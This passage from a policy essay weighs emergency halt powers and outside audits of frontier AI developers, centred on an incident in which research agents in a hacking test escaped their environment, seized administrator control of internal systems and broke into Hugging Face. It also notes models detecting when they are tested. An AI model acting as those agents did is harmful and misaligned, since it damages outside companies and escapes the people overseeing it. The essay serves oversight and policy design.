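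Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, raised a different objection in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*. He argued that the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI, and that restricting its deployment does not address catastrophic risk. One can accept the point about deployment while doubting his larger claim about what survival requires. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a power over releases would not have applied to it. Amodei himself wrote that governments might need more aggressive measures, perhaps relatively soon.

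### The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would cover more of a developer's internal activity. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

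The definition is looser than it sounds. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, and "imminent" describes that risk rather than the resulting harm. On a literal reading, a model that could foreseeably help someone cause such damage next year poses a "present" risk today. Leicht paraphrased the test as an imminent risk of "catastrophic harm", which sounds more like an emergency. A court might well read the bill his way, but the drafters could remove the doubt by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

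The Hugging Face attack would have been a hard case under either reading. It did little economic damage, so the Secretary would have had to argue that the same agents could foreseeably cause a billion dollars' worth in a single incident. That argument was plausible because the agents controlled parts of another company's servers, but OpenAI could have contested it.

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before the order, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for that, the Secretary can skip both steps but must explain why in writing. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. To go further, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based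 on the facts at the time.

A developer can challenge a provisional order by requesting a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. The developer can also apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, also judges whether the evidence is adequate. Until a final order follows, the courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer that defied an order would risk a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

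The Secretary could order a halt to only certain uses or certain people's access, or forbid any use that lacks a named safeguard. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by retraining the model slightly.

The licensed verifier's duty to refer such a risk to the Secretary amounts to an alert, since the Secretary decides what happens next.

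The bill would also restrict Leicht's informal approach. Federal officials, including the president, could limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency section, and a developer could sue over any attempt to do so by other means. An official could still phone to ask questions, but a call that pressed a company to stop might not survive a legal challenge. This would protect developers from arbitrary demands, but it would also make everyone depend on one Secretary's willingness to act.

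These terms may change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that the sponsors were rewriting the bill so that stronger state laws would remain in force, and that they had not released the full new text.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the largest companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the triggers as loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Those thresholds are far lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the department could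 not act before an incident.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents inside structured testing. The draft text is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, which may explain the gap. To cover this kind of incident, a halt power has to include models used only internally and incidents that occur during tests.

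### What OpenAI stopped in July

OpenAI imposed several halts on itself that summer, which it described in its technical report on the incident. They show that a stop can cover many different things. The hacking test in the table is ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The software store is the internal service that agents used as a message board.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI stopped |
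|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and staff traced this to the hacking test | Nothing |
| 4–5 July | Agents' traffic crashed the software store, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it | The store, and the agents' credentials for it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Agents reached the internet through the store and collected Hugging Face users' credentials | Nothing |
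| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to more intrusions inside OpenAI, and then to the link with Hugging Face | The hacking test, and at first all outbound network access from the research environment |
| 23–25 July | Staff continued to contain the models | All reported work with the research model's family, then all training and use of the model and its derivatives |
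| 29 July | Staff found another version from the same family in light use | That version |

Cutting off tools or network access is the mildest kind of stop. The model can still answer questions, but it can't act on other systems. Staff can often do this quickly, and it would usually be enough to stop agents from attacking an outside company. Stopping a test ends one set of runs without interrupting the AI developer's other work, though agents in other tests may behave the same way.

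A halt to training is also meant to prevent a model from learning something harmful. The agents that invented a new message board on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board was open. OpenAI does not claim that the training caused the behaviour, but the sequence suggests that continuing a flawed training run can have effects that outlast it. A halt to internal use stops staff and other systems from relying on the model, which matters most when the model is helping to build its successor.

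A model's release is the most visible activity to halt and the easiest to define. Reversing a release is practical only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy.

OpenAI made all these decisions itself. On 27 June, its on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Incident responders took the software store offline on 5 July, and executives received regular reports during the larger response later that month. The first stop lasted two days, while the later ones had no fixed end. OpenAI decided case by case which work could restart under tighter network, prompt and monitoring controls.

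Stopping one family of models also took time. All training and use of the main model ended five days after the first link to Hugging Face, and staff found the last stray version four days later. If an official had ordered OpenAI to stop using a model immediately, the company might have sincerely but wrongly confirmed that it had. The Kill Switch bill's requirement that companies maintain a working means of shutdown is therefore sensible. A mandate could require evaluators to check it by asking for a list of every place a model runs.

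OpenAI moved the affected versions into restricted storage. This probably explains why the outside investigators could not query the main model in August, and it suggests that OpenAI had kept the model but blocked all access to it. A halt order should let investigators run the stopped model under tight security. Otherwise the halt also prevents anyone from finding out how serious the danger was.

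### Why a halt would have come too late

The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, and the intrusion ended on 13 July. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source of the attack until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. An official with the power to halt any model in the country would have had no reason to call OpenAI during the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved.

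The speed of the attack makes the problem worse. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level control of several of the company's server clusters. Under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit for referrals, a verifier that spotted the break-in at the start could have waited until it was over to refer it. The bill also requires verifiers to act as soon as practicable, which should prevent such a delay, but an upper limit of a few hours would suit this kind of danger better.

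The stops of 20 July still did some good. A day earlier, agents had gained wide control over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and set up connections that could have exposed some of those systems to the internet. A halt can limit further harm even when it comes too late to prevent the event that prompted it.

A much better opportunity to stop came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The monitoring tool had worked, and staff had correctly concluded that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but they chose not to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that even in early July, the managers responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the message board.

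An embedded evaluator who received the same alerts might have asked for a stop that day. But outsiders can misjudge alerts too, and a network scan during a hacking test doesn't look alarming on its own. A rule written in advance would have been more dependable. Under it, a test would stop if agents used a system as a route out of their test environment, and would stay stopped until someone outside the team running it had looked at the logs. OpenAI says the guardrails it uses in its products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe, so an automatic trigger seems technically feasible. The evaluator would then check that the trigger exists, that nobody has switched it off, and that its alerts reach someone outside the company at the same time as they reach staff.

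### False alarms

Faster alarms will often be wrong, because dangerous runs are probably rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers start 1,000 runs in a year and 2 of them are dangerous. An alarm detects 90% of the dangerous runs and goes off by mistake in 5% of the safe ones. On average it will catch 1.8 dangerous runs (90% of 2) and flag 49.9 safe ones (5% of 998), so about 3.5% of its roughly 52 alarms will be real.

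In general, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of runs that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. When *p* is very small, most alarms are false even if the alarm is quite accurate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would barely change the share of real alarms, but cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 15%.

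This affects how long a stop should last. If each alarm stopped a run for 45 days, the longest a provisional order can last under the FRONTIER Act, safe runs would lose about 2,250 days in total. Each alarm could instead stop a run for three days while someone makes a second, equally accurate check, and only the runs that fail it would stay stopped for another 45 days. About four runs would fail, and safe runs would lose about 260 days in total. However, the second check would wrongly clear one in ten of the dangerous runs that the alarm had caught.

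The calculation assumes that errors in the two checks are independent, which may not be true. For instance, both checks could rely on a model's written reasoning when the model has mistakenly concluded that its target is a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as network records, and preferably different people. Three days would be too short for a full inquiry, so the check would have to focus on whether the run is doing something dangerous now and leave the causes for later.

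The standard of proof should rise with the length of the stop. Credible evidence of a defined danger should be enough for a three-day halt. An alarm that is right 3.5% of the time could never meet a "more likely than not" standard. After the second check, about 39% of the remaining alarms would be real. Although that is still below even odds, such a high chance of a catastrophe is a strong reason to keep a run stopped while investigators find out more. The FRONTIER Act also requires more evidence over time, moving from a preliminary determination to a written finding, but its first stage is long for a decision based on so little evidence.

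With dozens of false alarms for every two real ones, most developers who appeal would be right. Their appeals need to be heard within days by someone other than the official who issued the order. The halt should stay in force during the appeal, because suspending it would let a dangerous run continue. Developers hold most of the evidence that could clear them, and a quick hearing gives them a good reason to open their logs. The official should have to justify any extension of the halt.

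Narrowing the trigger improves the odds that an alarm is correct more than almost anything else. Suppose the alarm covers only runs in which an agent has already left its test environment, and that 1 in 10 of those runs is dangerous, again an invented figure. The same alarm would then be correct two times out of three. A mandate that allows halts only after certain written warning signs will fail to stop some dangerous runs, but officials and developers are more likely to respect a power that is usually used correctly.

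### Mine inspectors and workplace inspectors

US safety law gives two sets of federal inspectors very different powers over imminent danger. Under the Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds such a danger in a mine must order the operator to withdraw everyone from the affected area except those needed to deal with the danger. The order takes effect without a judge's approval and stays in force until an inspector decides the danger is over. Once the order is issued, the operator can challenge it before an independent commission.

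Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers most other private workplaces, generally cannot do this. An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger warns the employer and the workers, asks the employer to remove the danger, and recommends that the Labor Department seek a court order. Without first hearing the employer, a judge can grant a temporary order that lasts no more than five days.

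An OSHA inspector can do something like issue an alert and recommend a stop, while a mine inspector can order a halt that doesn't lapse by itself. Agents that can spread through a network overnight are more like a gas build-up than a badly guarded machine, which is a reason to let AI evaluators act as quickly as a mine inspector. But evaluators have few measurements like the mine inspector's methane reading, which can be compared with a known limit, so their alarms will be wrong more often.

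The size of the stop also matters. A mine inspector can clear the affected area without closing the whole company. An AI inspector could similarly stop one test, or cut one group of agents off from the network, on their own authority. Ordering a halt to all training of a model, or the withdrawal of a product used by millions, is a much larger step, and a judge's second opinion seems worth waiting a day or two for. A drafter could reasonably borrow from both laws by letting inspectors order small, reversible stops immediately and leaving larger ones to the courts.

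Both kinds of inspector work for the government. Giving a private evaluator such as METR the legal power to shut down a company's work would raise constitutional questions about delegating public authority, and voters could not hold the evaluator to account. A developer could instead agree by contract to pause a run when its evaluator raises the alarm. This would avoid the constitutional questions, but the obligation would last only as long as the contract.

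### Cost, liability and the risk of disuse

Developers can object that a halted training run leaves costly computers idle and gives competitors time to catch up, and that a halted product can harm customers who depend on it. Supporters of the Kill Switch bill reply that reliable controls let companies move faster. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network in a statement released by Rep. Lieu's office. That may be true over several years, but a company whose run is stopped for no good reason still loses time and money.

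OpenAI's experience is a better answer. Its July stops applied to tests and research models, and it reported that the incident did not affect the functionality or availability of its products. Short, partial stops inside the research environment seem manageable, at least for a company that size. There is little evidence here of how disruptive it would be to withdraw a popular model, so the case for caution is much stronger for withdrawals.

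The FRONTIER Act also limits the commercial damage a little, because the Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order when issuing it, though Congress would hear of it within three days. If the Secretary later found no imminent catastrophic risk and rescinded the order, the bill would require the Secretary to publish that decision and its basis, with some redactions allowed. Customers and investors would then learn of the mistake and the reasons for lifting the order at the same time. The Secretary would not have to publish anything about a provisional order that lapsed.

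Liability is a more serious problem for evaluators than for officials. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff might hesitate to raise an alarm if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could sue it for the cost of a mistake. The bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk materialises, except in cases of wilful misconduct. This covers a verifier that missed a danger, but it does not clearly cover one that raised a false alarm, because then no risk materialised. The gap discourages evaluators from raising an alarm in uncertain cases, which are the most common.

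A short clause protecting referrals made in good faith would largely fix this. It also helps that an official, not the evaluator, issues the order. The bill's licensing rules give verifiers a reason to raise problems, since a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody will ever use the power. The first Secretary to stop a leading developer's work would face angry investors, questions about competition with China, and a fair chance of being wrong. An evaluator that depends on the company's goodwill also has reasons to wait for more evidence. If everyone finds a reason not to use the power, the public may feel protected when it is not.

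Small stops reduce this pressure, because an official can pause one test without risking their career. Automatic triggers reduce it further by making the halt the default, so that someone has to decide to resume. A company could hold drills in which an evaluator calls for a stop without warning and measures how long the staff take to carry it out. The drills would also find stray copies of a model before an emergency.

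For larger stops, the law can make officials explain why they did not act. Workers can go to court if the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily refuses to seek an order against an imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. The twice-yearly reports to Congress it requires must list the orders the Secretary issues, but not the warnings the Secretary receives and sets aside. State attorneys general who sign up would get copies of verifiers' referrals, so there would still be some record of a warning outside the Secretary's office. Requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a day or two, with a copy to Congress, would leave the decision with the Secretary but make it much harder to avoid.

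## Arguments for starting narrow

An evaluator with all three powers in Leicht's remit would need skilled staff, reliable tests, political backing, access to secrets and rules that work in practice. People who want a narrow first mandate doubt that all of these exist yet. Their five main arguments support different kinds of narrowness. For example, a shortage of staff is a reason to cover fewer companies or tasks, while concern about trade secrets is a reason to limit the evaluator's access.

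### Capacity

Third-party evaluators must understand frontier models well enough to find what a developer has missed, and few people do. If a mandate requires more work than these people can do, the work will be late or poor. The first mandate should therefore require only what existing evaluators can deliver.

The strongest proposal now before a state legislature, a section of Massachusetts' Mass Wins Act, would require an annual audit of each company's compliance with its safety practices and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin (2026) writes in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to staff such a regime. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called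 ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask", though she thought a strong effort could meet it.

People seem to be scarcer than money. METR had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite raising substantial funding. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR then had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. At that salary, the roughly $71 million in commitments METR announced in August would pay for about 140 years of one person's work, excluding computing and other costs. Yet in October METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

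Those numbers are small for the work involved. Anthropic has six METR employees on its premises, and at least one critic thinks six is far too few. If METR sent the same number to Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, it would need 30 people in all, more than half its staff, leaving the rest to run its other tests, reviews and investigations.

Commercial firms are growing faster. Vals AI went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reported. But it isn't obvious that people hired to build industry benchmarks could investigate an attack by 700 agents. Accenture has far more staff than any nonprofit in the field, but it has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, whose AI tools it promotes to other firms. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers, practitioners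 and heads of organisations asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture would probably fail that condition. A mandate with strict independence rules would therefore leave fewer evaluators to choose from, at least at first.

Even individuals without business ties are hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

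One reply is that a mandate would itself bring in money and staff. Leicht argues that official recognition would help evaluators recruit by showing leading researchers that they can have as much influence outside a developer as on its safety team. Firms are also more likely to train auditors once the law guarantees them customers. Few people will train to do audits that nobody is required to buy, so lawmakers who wait until there are enough auditors may wait a long time.

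Lawmakers can also allow time for hiring. Illinois passed its audit law, SB 315, in July 2026 but does not require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission audits until January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill that would build up the supply of verification organisations in stages. Jacobs told Irwin that the government would do some of the work in the meantime.

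This reply is right about the long run but weaker for the first year or two, because METR's experience suggests that funding can grow much faster than the number of people who know how to use it. A mandate requiring deep assessments of every large developer next spring would probably fail or give much of the work to firms that were not ready for it.

But the shortage of evaluators is a reason only to limit the amount of work, not to weaken their access or publication rights. Evaluators with a legal right to see a document need no more staff than those who have to ask for it, and might need fewer. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Mikita Balesni, one of the three employees OpenAI fired, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements to their access. Evaluators with clear rights could spend that time evaluating. A first mandate might reasonably cover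 only three companies or one kind of risk, but it should give evaluators everything they need to do the work well.

### Measurement

The argument from measurement is that a first mandate should not ask evaluators for broad safety certification. A test shows how a model behaved under particular conditions, but a certificate of safety makes a claim about conditions that nobody tested. If test results carry over poorly to those conditions, evaluators who have to certify models will claim more than they know.

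Much of the evidence for this comes from evaluators themselves. Alex Mallen's doubts about drawing conclusions beyond the test setting are typical. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Results have more sources of variation when a test covers a full system rather than a single model, and more still when several agents work together. "It's a mess," she said. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, the kind of case she thinks tests handle worst.

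A clean test result can be weak evidence of safety. If a model behaves safely in all of *n* independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, that limit is 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million real uses. More runs lower the limit, but it applies to real use only if real use resembles the test, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how models act when they believe nobody is watching.

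Measuring what a model can do is also getting harder. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of the longest tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks the model can do and others it can't, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

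Lee also pointed out that the tests mostly use self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check, whereas real work depends on other people, its goals change, and people can often disagree about whether the result is any good. Harder tasks alone wouldn't fix this.

METR has since tried to address both problems. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical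 arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often studied such tests, welcomed the change but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

A model's scores on coding and mathematics can rise quickly while its judgement lags behind, and a single certificate would hide the difference. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published before February 2025, judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. It also found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area did not show that the model was harmless in another. The evidence from 2026 gives little reason to think that the science can now support certificates.

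The reply to this argument is that nearly all of it is right, but much of an evaluator's work involves less prediction. An investigator mostly asks what has already happened. Someone examining a company's practices can check whether it held a promised review or whether its monitors covered every group of agents. These questions can be difficult, but their answers don't depend on whether a test resembles the real world.

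METR's spring assessment of four companies took roughly this approach. It put little weight on benchmarks of how models tend to behave or on staged demonstrations of misalignment, and relied more on real incidents, the companies' monitoring and the incentives that training creates. The METR progress report calls periodic assessments of a company a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than assessments of a single model at its release.

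Some prediction remains. An investigator who judges whether a fix will work is making a forecast, and so is a reviewer who judges a company's safeguards adequate. Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would make the second kind of judgement, so the argument from measurement applies strongly to that part of the bill.

Poor tests are a reason to want more kinds of evidence, including logs, incident records and interviews with staff, rather than a reason to look at less. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that it was hard to say whether evaluations were sufficient, but that their results were still among the industry's best evidence about safety. Poor tests do justify limiting what an evaluator concludes. A first mandate can ask evaluators to report what they tested, what they found and how sure they are, and leave officials to decide whether the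 system is safe enough.

### Political feasibility

Some supporters of a narrow start would prefer a broad one but doubt they can get it. They argue that Congress is unlikely to create a full system soon, and the White House can ask companies for something smaller without a new law. Since more incidents may happen before Congress acts, they would rather have a limited arrangement now.

Irwin considered the FRONTIER Act unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Recent state bills also suggest that modest audit requirements are more likely to pass than ambitious ones. California's SB 1047, an early attempt to impose outside audits, failed in 2024. The original draft of New York's RAISE Act required companies to hire an outside auditor, but the version the governor signed did not. Illinois passed an audit requirement in 2026 that checks companies only against their own promises. These few cases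 are limited evidence, though, because the bills contained much besides audits and each had its own politics.

The White House accord supports the argument up to a point. It came less than three weeks after Leicht published his plan, and six companies signed it without any new law. OpenAI later cited it as one reason for its four pilots. An informal request from the president can evidently get companies to accept outside evaluators in principle.

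However, the accord gave evaluators much less than Leicht wanted. President Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would not interfere, CNBC reported. A quick informal arrangement may have little substance if an administration has little interest in using the evaluators.

An arrangement that rests on executive favour is also easy to withdraw. A president can lose interest, fall out with the evaluators or trade the arrangement away, and the next president has no obligation to keep it. Leicht calls the present system a "surprisingly sturdy house of cards". He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to cooperate because they wouldn't risk their stock market flotations by suing the government, but Anthropic has since completed its flotation, according to Newsroom America. That reason no longer applies to Anthropic, though a listed company still has other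 good reasons to avoid a fight with the White House.

Leicht proposes making the arrangement more formal in steps, from informal requests to contracts. Some evaluators might become federally funded research and development centres, private bodies that work for the government over the long term. Contracts would make the evaluators' funding and duties clearer and would be somewhat harder to abandon than informal requests. But they would bind only the government and the evaluators, so developers could still refuse access. They would also bring evaluators closer to the state, although Leicht chose private organisations partly to keep the state at a distance.

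State laws are another option besides an informal federal arrangement or a broad federal law. Illinois has already passed a binding requirement, though its audits will start late and cover relatively little, and Massachusetts legislators are negotiating a stronger one. Federal legislation could still override such laws, but for now they show that binding rules are possible.

The argument from feasibility therefore justifies accepting a limited executive arrangement while one is available. It would be a mistake to refuse an investigation this winter because a statute would be better. But the argument is much less useful for deciding what a statute should contain once one becomes possible, because a drafter who has the votes for a broader law has no reason to copy the limits of an arrangement made without those votes.

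### Confidentiality and intrusion

Frontier developers hold secrets that competitors, criminals and foreign governments want. Each person given access to them adds some risk of a leak. Evaluators who act on the government's behalf also bring the state closer to the daily work of private companies. On this argument, a first mandate should give each evaluator only the access its task requires.

The risk of a leak is real. In August, METR (2026) disclosed attacks on its own systems, although they apparently exposed nothing sensitive. The field's small size adds to the risk. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some staff from AI companies. Nothing suggests that this has led to a leak, but a company with a valuable training method might reasonably worry about who else works there.

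OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is an example of limited access. Apollo will see the models' reasoning and rewards from training runs, but only for agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News. These limits are understandable for a company that has never given outsiders this much access. They also reduce intrusion on employees, who might not expect an outsider to read their personal messages to colleagues.

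An evaluator may need the information that a developer most wants to protect. This was true of the architectural details behind METR's spring conclusions and of much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted in the autumn. Commercially valuable information is often relevant to risk, because the methods that make a model more capable can also make it more dangerous.

Limits can also steer evaluators away from examining how a company makes decisions. Transluce's first pilot at OpenAI covers the company's alignment tests, but information on how the results affect decisions to release models will come only in the follow-on assessment, according to Mowshowitz. A company can run excellent tests and ignore the results, so this information matters at least as much as the tests. Mowshowitz also reports that METR asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example, but the first phase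 covers a single training run.

Strict confidentiality can silence people it wasn't meant to restrict. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were confused about what to believe, afraid to speak, and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed that characterisation, but evaluators will learn less if employees even suspect that an innocent conversation could get them fired.

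Most of these problems are easier to solve if a mandate treats access and disclosure separately. An evaluator can read a training method on the developer's computers without taking a copy or describing it to the public. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Measures like these protect secrets by controlling who sees them and where the information can go, and they harm an evaluation much less than excluding a whole subject would.

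Keeping the state at a distance requires a similar compromise. Officials can usually work from an evaluator's conclusions without reading a company's internal messages. They will sometimes need the evidence too, for instance when a company and its evaluator disagree about a redaction or when someone has to decide on a halt. Confidentiality is therefore a good reason to limit access to a small number of vetted people working under tight security, and to show officials the underlying material only for stated reasons. It is a weak reason to keep the material from evaluators entirely.

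### Learning

Nobody has much experience with embedded evaluation, and it has no agreed standards yet. Laws are hard to change once companies and officials have organised themselves around them. If Congress wrote detailed rules now, it could lock in the wrong ones. It seems better to try different terms on a small scale and keep those that work.

Governments start narrow in two ways. In staged regulation, duties take effect gradually, often starting with the largest companies or the simplest requirements. In experimental regulation, an authority applies a rule to part of a field and compares the results with the rest. In 2005, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended its price restrictions on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) for about 1,000 stocks and kept them for similar ones. After studying the results, it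 removed the restrictions altogether in 2007, but it adopted a modified version in 2010, after the financial crisis. The trial worked well as an experiment because the commission had a comparison group and a decision to make at the end. The reversal shows that lessons from a trial in calm conditions may not hold later.

The Illinois law is staged, with a delayed start and a revenue threshold. UK AISI has also described a staged scheme for its tests. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including reporting. A worrying or surprising result leads to closer work with some expert testing, and a serious one leads to studies that can last several weeks. This saves scarce experts for the cases that need them, but it depends on the automated tests not missing the danger, which UK AISI acknowledged as an open question.

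Evaluators have already learned from small trials. The Hugging Face investigators learned how much a second and third visit could add. METR staff have tested the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. Two companies are a small sample, but running similar exercises at both makes it easier to tell a common weakness from one company's mistake.

OpenAI's four pilots will be harder to compare because they differ in their questions, access and reporting rules, and probably in length. If Apollo learns more than Transluce, nobody will know whether this was because it had more time, better access or an easier question. There are too few frontier developers for an experiment like the one with stocks, but two evaluators could study the same question at the same company under different terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter makes a similar request, that companies embed several organisations and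 encourage them to share how their conclusions differ.

Other people can learn from a trial only if they hear about the results, and the trial can improve the rules only if someone acts on those results. METR's early work on GPT-4 met neither condition, because its findings were confidential and nobody had formally agreed to use them. OpenAI's four pilots are better in this respect, though the public will probably learn much less from Goodfire's and Transluce's than from Apollo's.

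Apollo's right to explain publicly how OpenAI's terms limit its work addresses part of this problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Even if OpenAI redacts a finding, other evaluators can learn which terms limited the evaluation. A developer gives up little by granting this right, and it makes a restricted pilot much more useful to whoever writes the next agreement.

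Publication alone doesn't guarantee change. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development. OpenAI has not said which results would lead it to grant more access, so it could keep running pilots without ever having to decide whether to expand it.

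Learning slowly also has a drawback. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed the length of tasks that models could complete doubling about every four months. Illinois allowed almost 18 months between signing its law and starting the audits. If the trend continued, task length would grow more than twentyfold over that period. METR stresses that its measurements are noisy, but even at half that pace, lessons from early pilots could be out of date before anyone wrote them into law.

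The argument from learning is still good, and it is the only one of the five that would favour a trial even if money, staff and political support were plentiful. It favours short trials that start soon, with published terms and results and a deadline for deciding what to change. Apollo's pilot is short and will end with public reports, but it has no deadline for a decision on wider access.

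## Arguments for a broader start

Most people who want a broader first mandate accept that evaluators are scarce and their tests are weak, but they worry that an evaluator could do everything a narrow mandate requires and still miss the danger. The most developed proposal for a broader mandate came out in January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face attack.

### The proposal for whole-company audits

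*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how private auditors could examine an entire frontier developer. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, although only the lead author, Miles Brundage of AVERI, necessarily endorses all of it. Some of the authors have an interest in the outcome because their employers would be obvious candidates to do the auditing.

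Auditors would verify the company's claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. They would also check its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including loss of control), theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would deal mainly with catastrophic risk, so they would have little reason to look at emotional dependence.

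For each risk, auditors would examine the models and the software around them, the company's computing hardware, and how its managers make decisions. They would examine hardware because a large training run needs a lot of it. If auditors can account for all of a company's computing power, they can tell whether it has trained an undisclosed major model.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much auditors have checked themselves rather than taken on trust. Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3, have similar names but describe only what evaluators receive to test for dangerous capabilities.

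| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Undisclosed systems, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Several systems in more depth, safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents, staff from across the company | Problems in anything they did not sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
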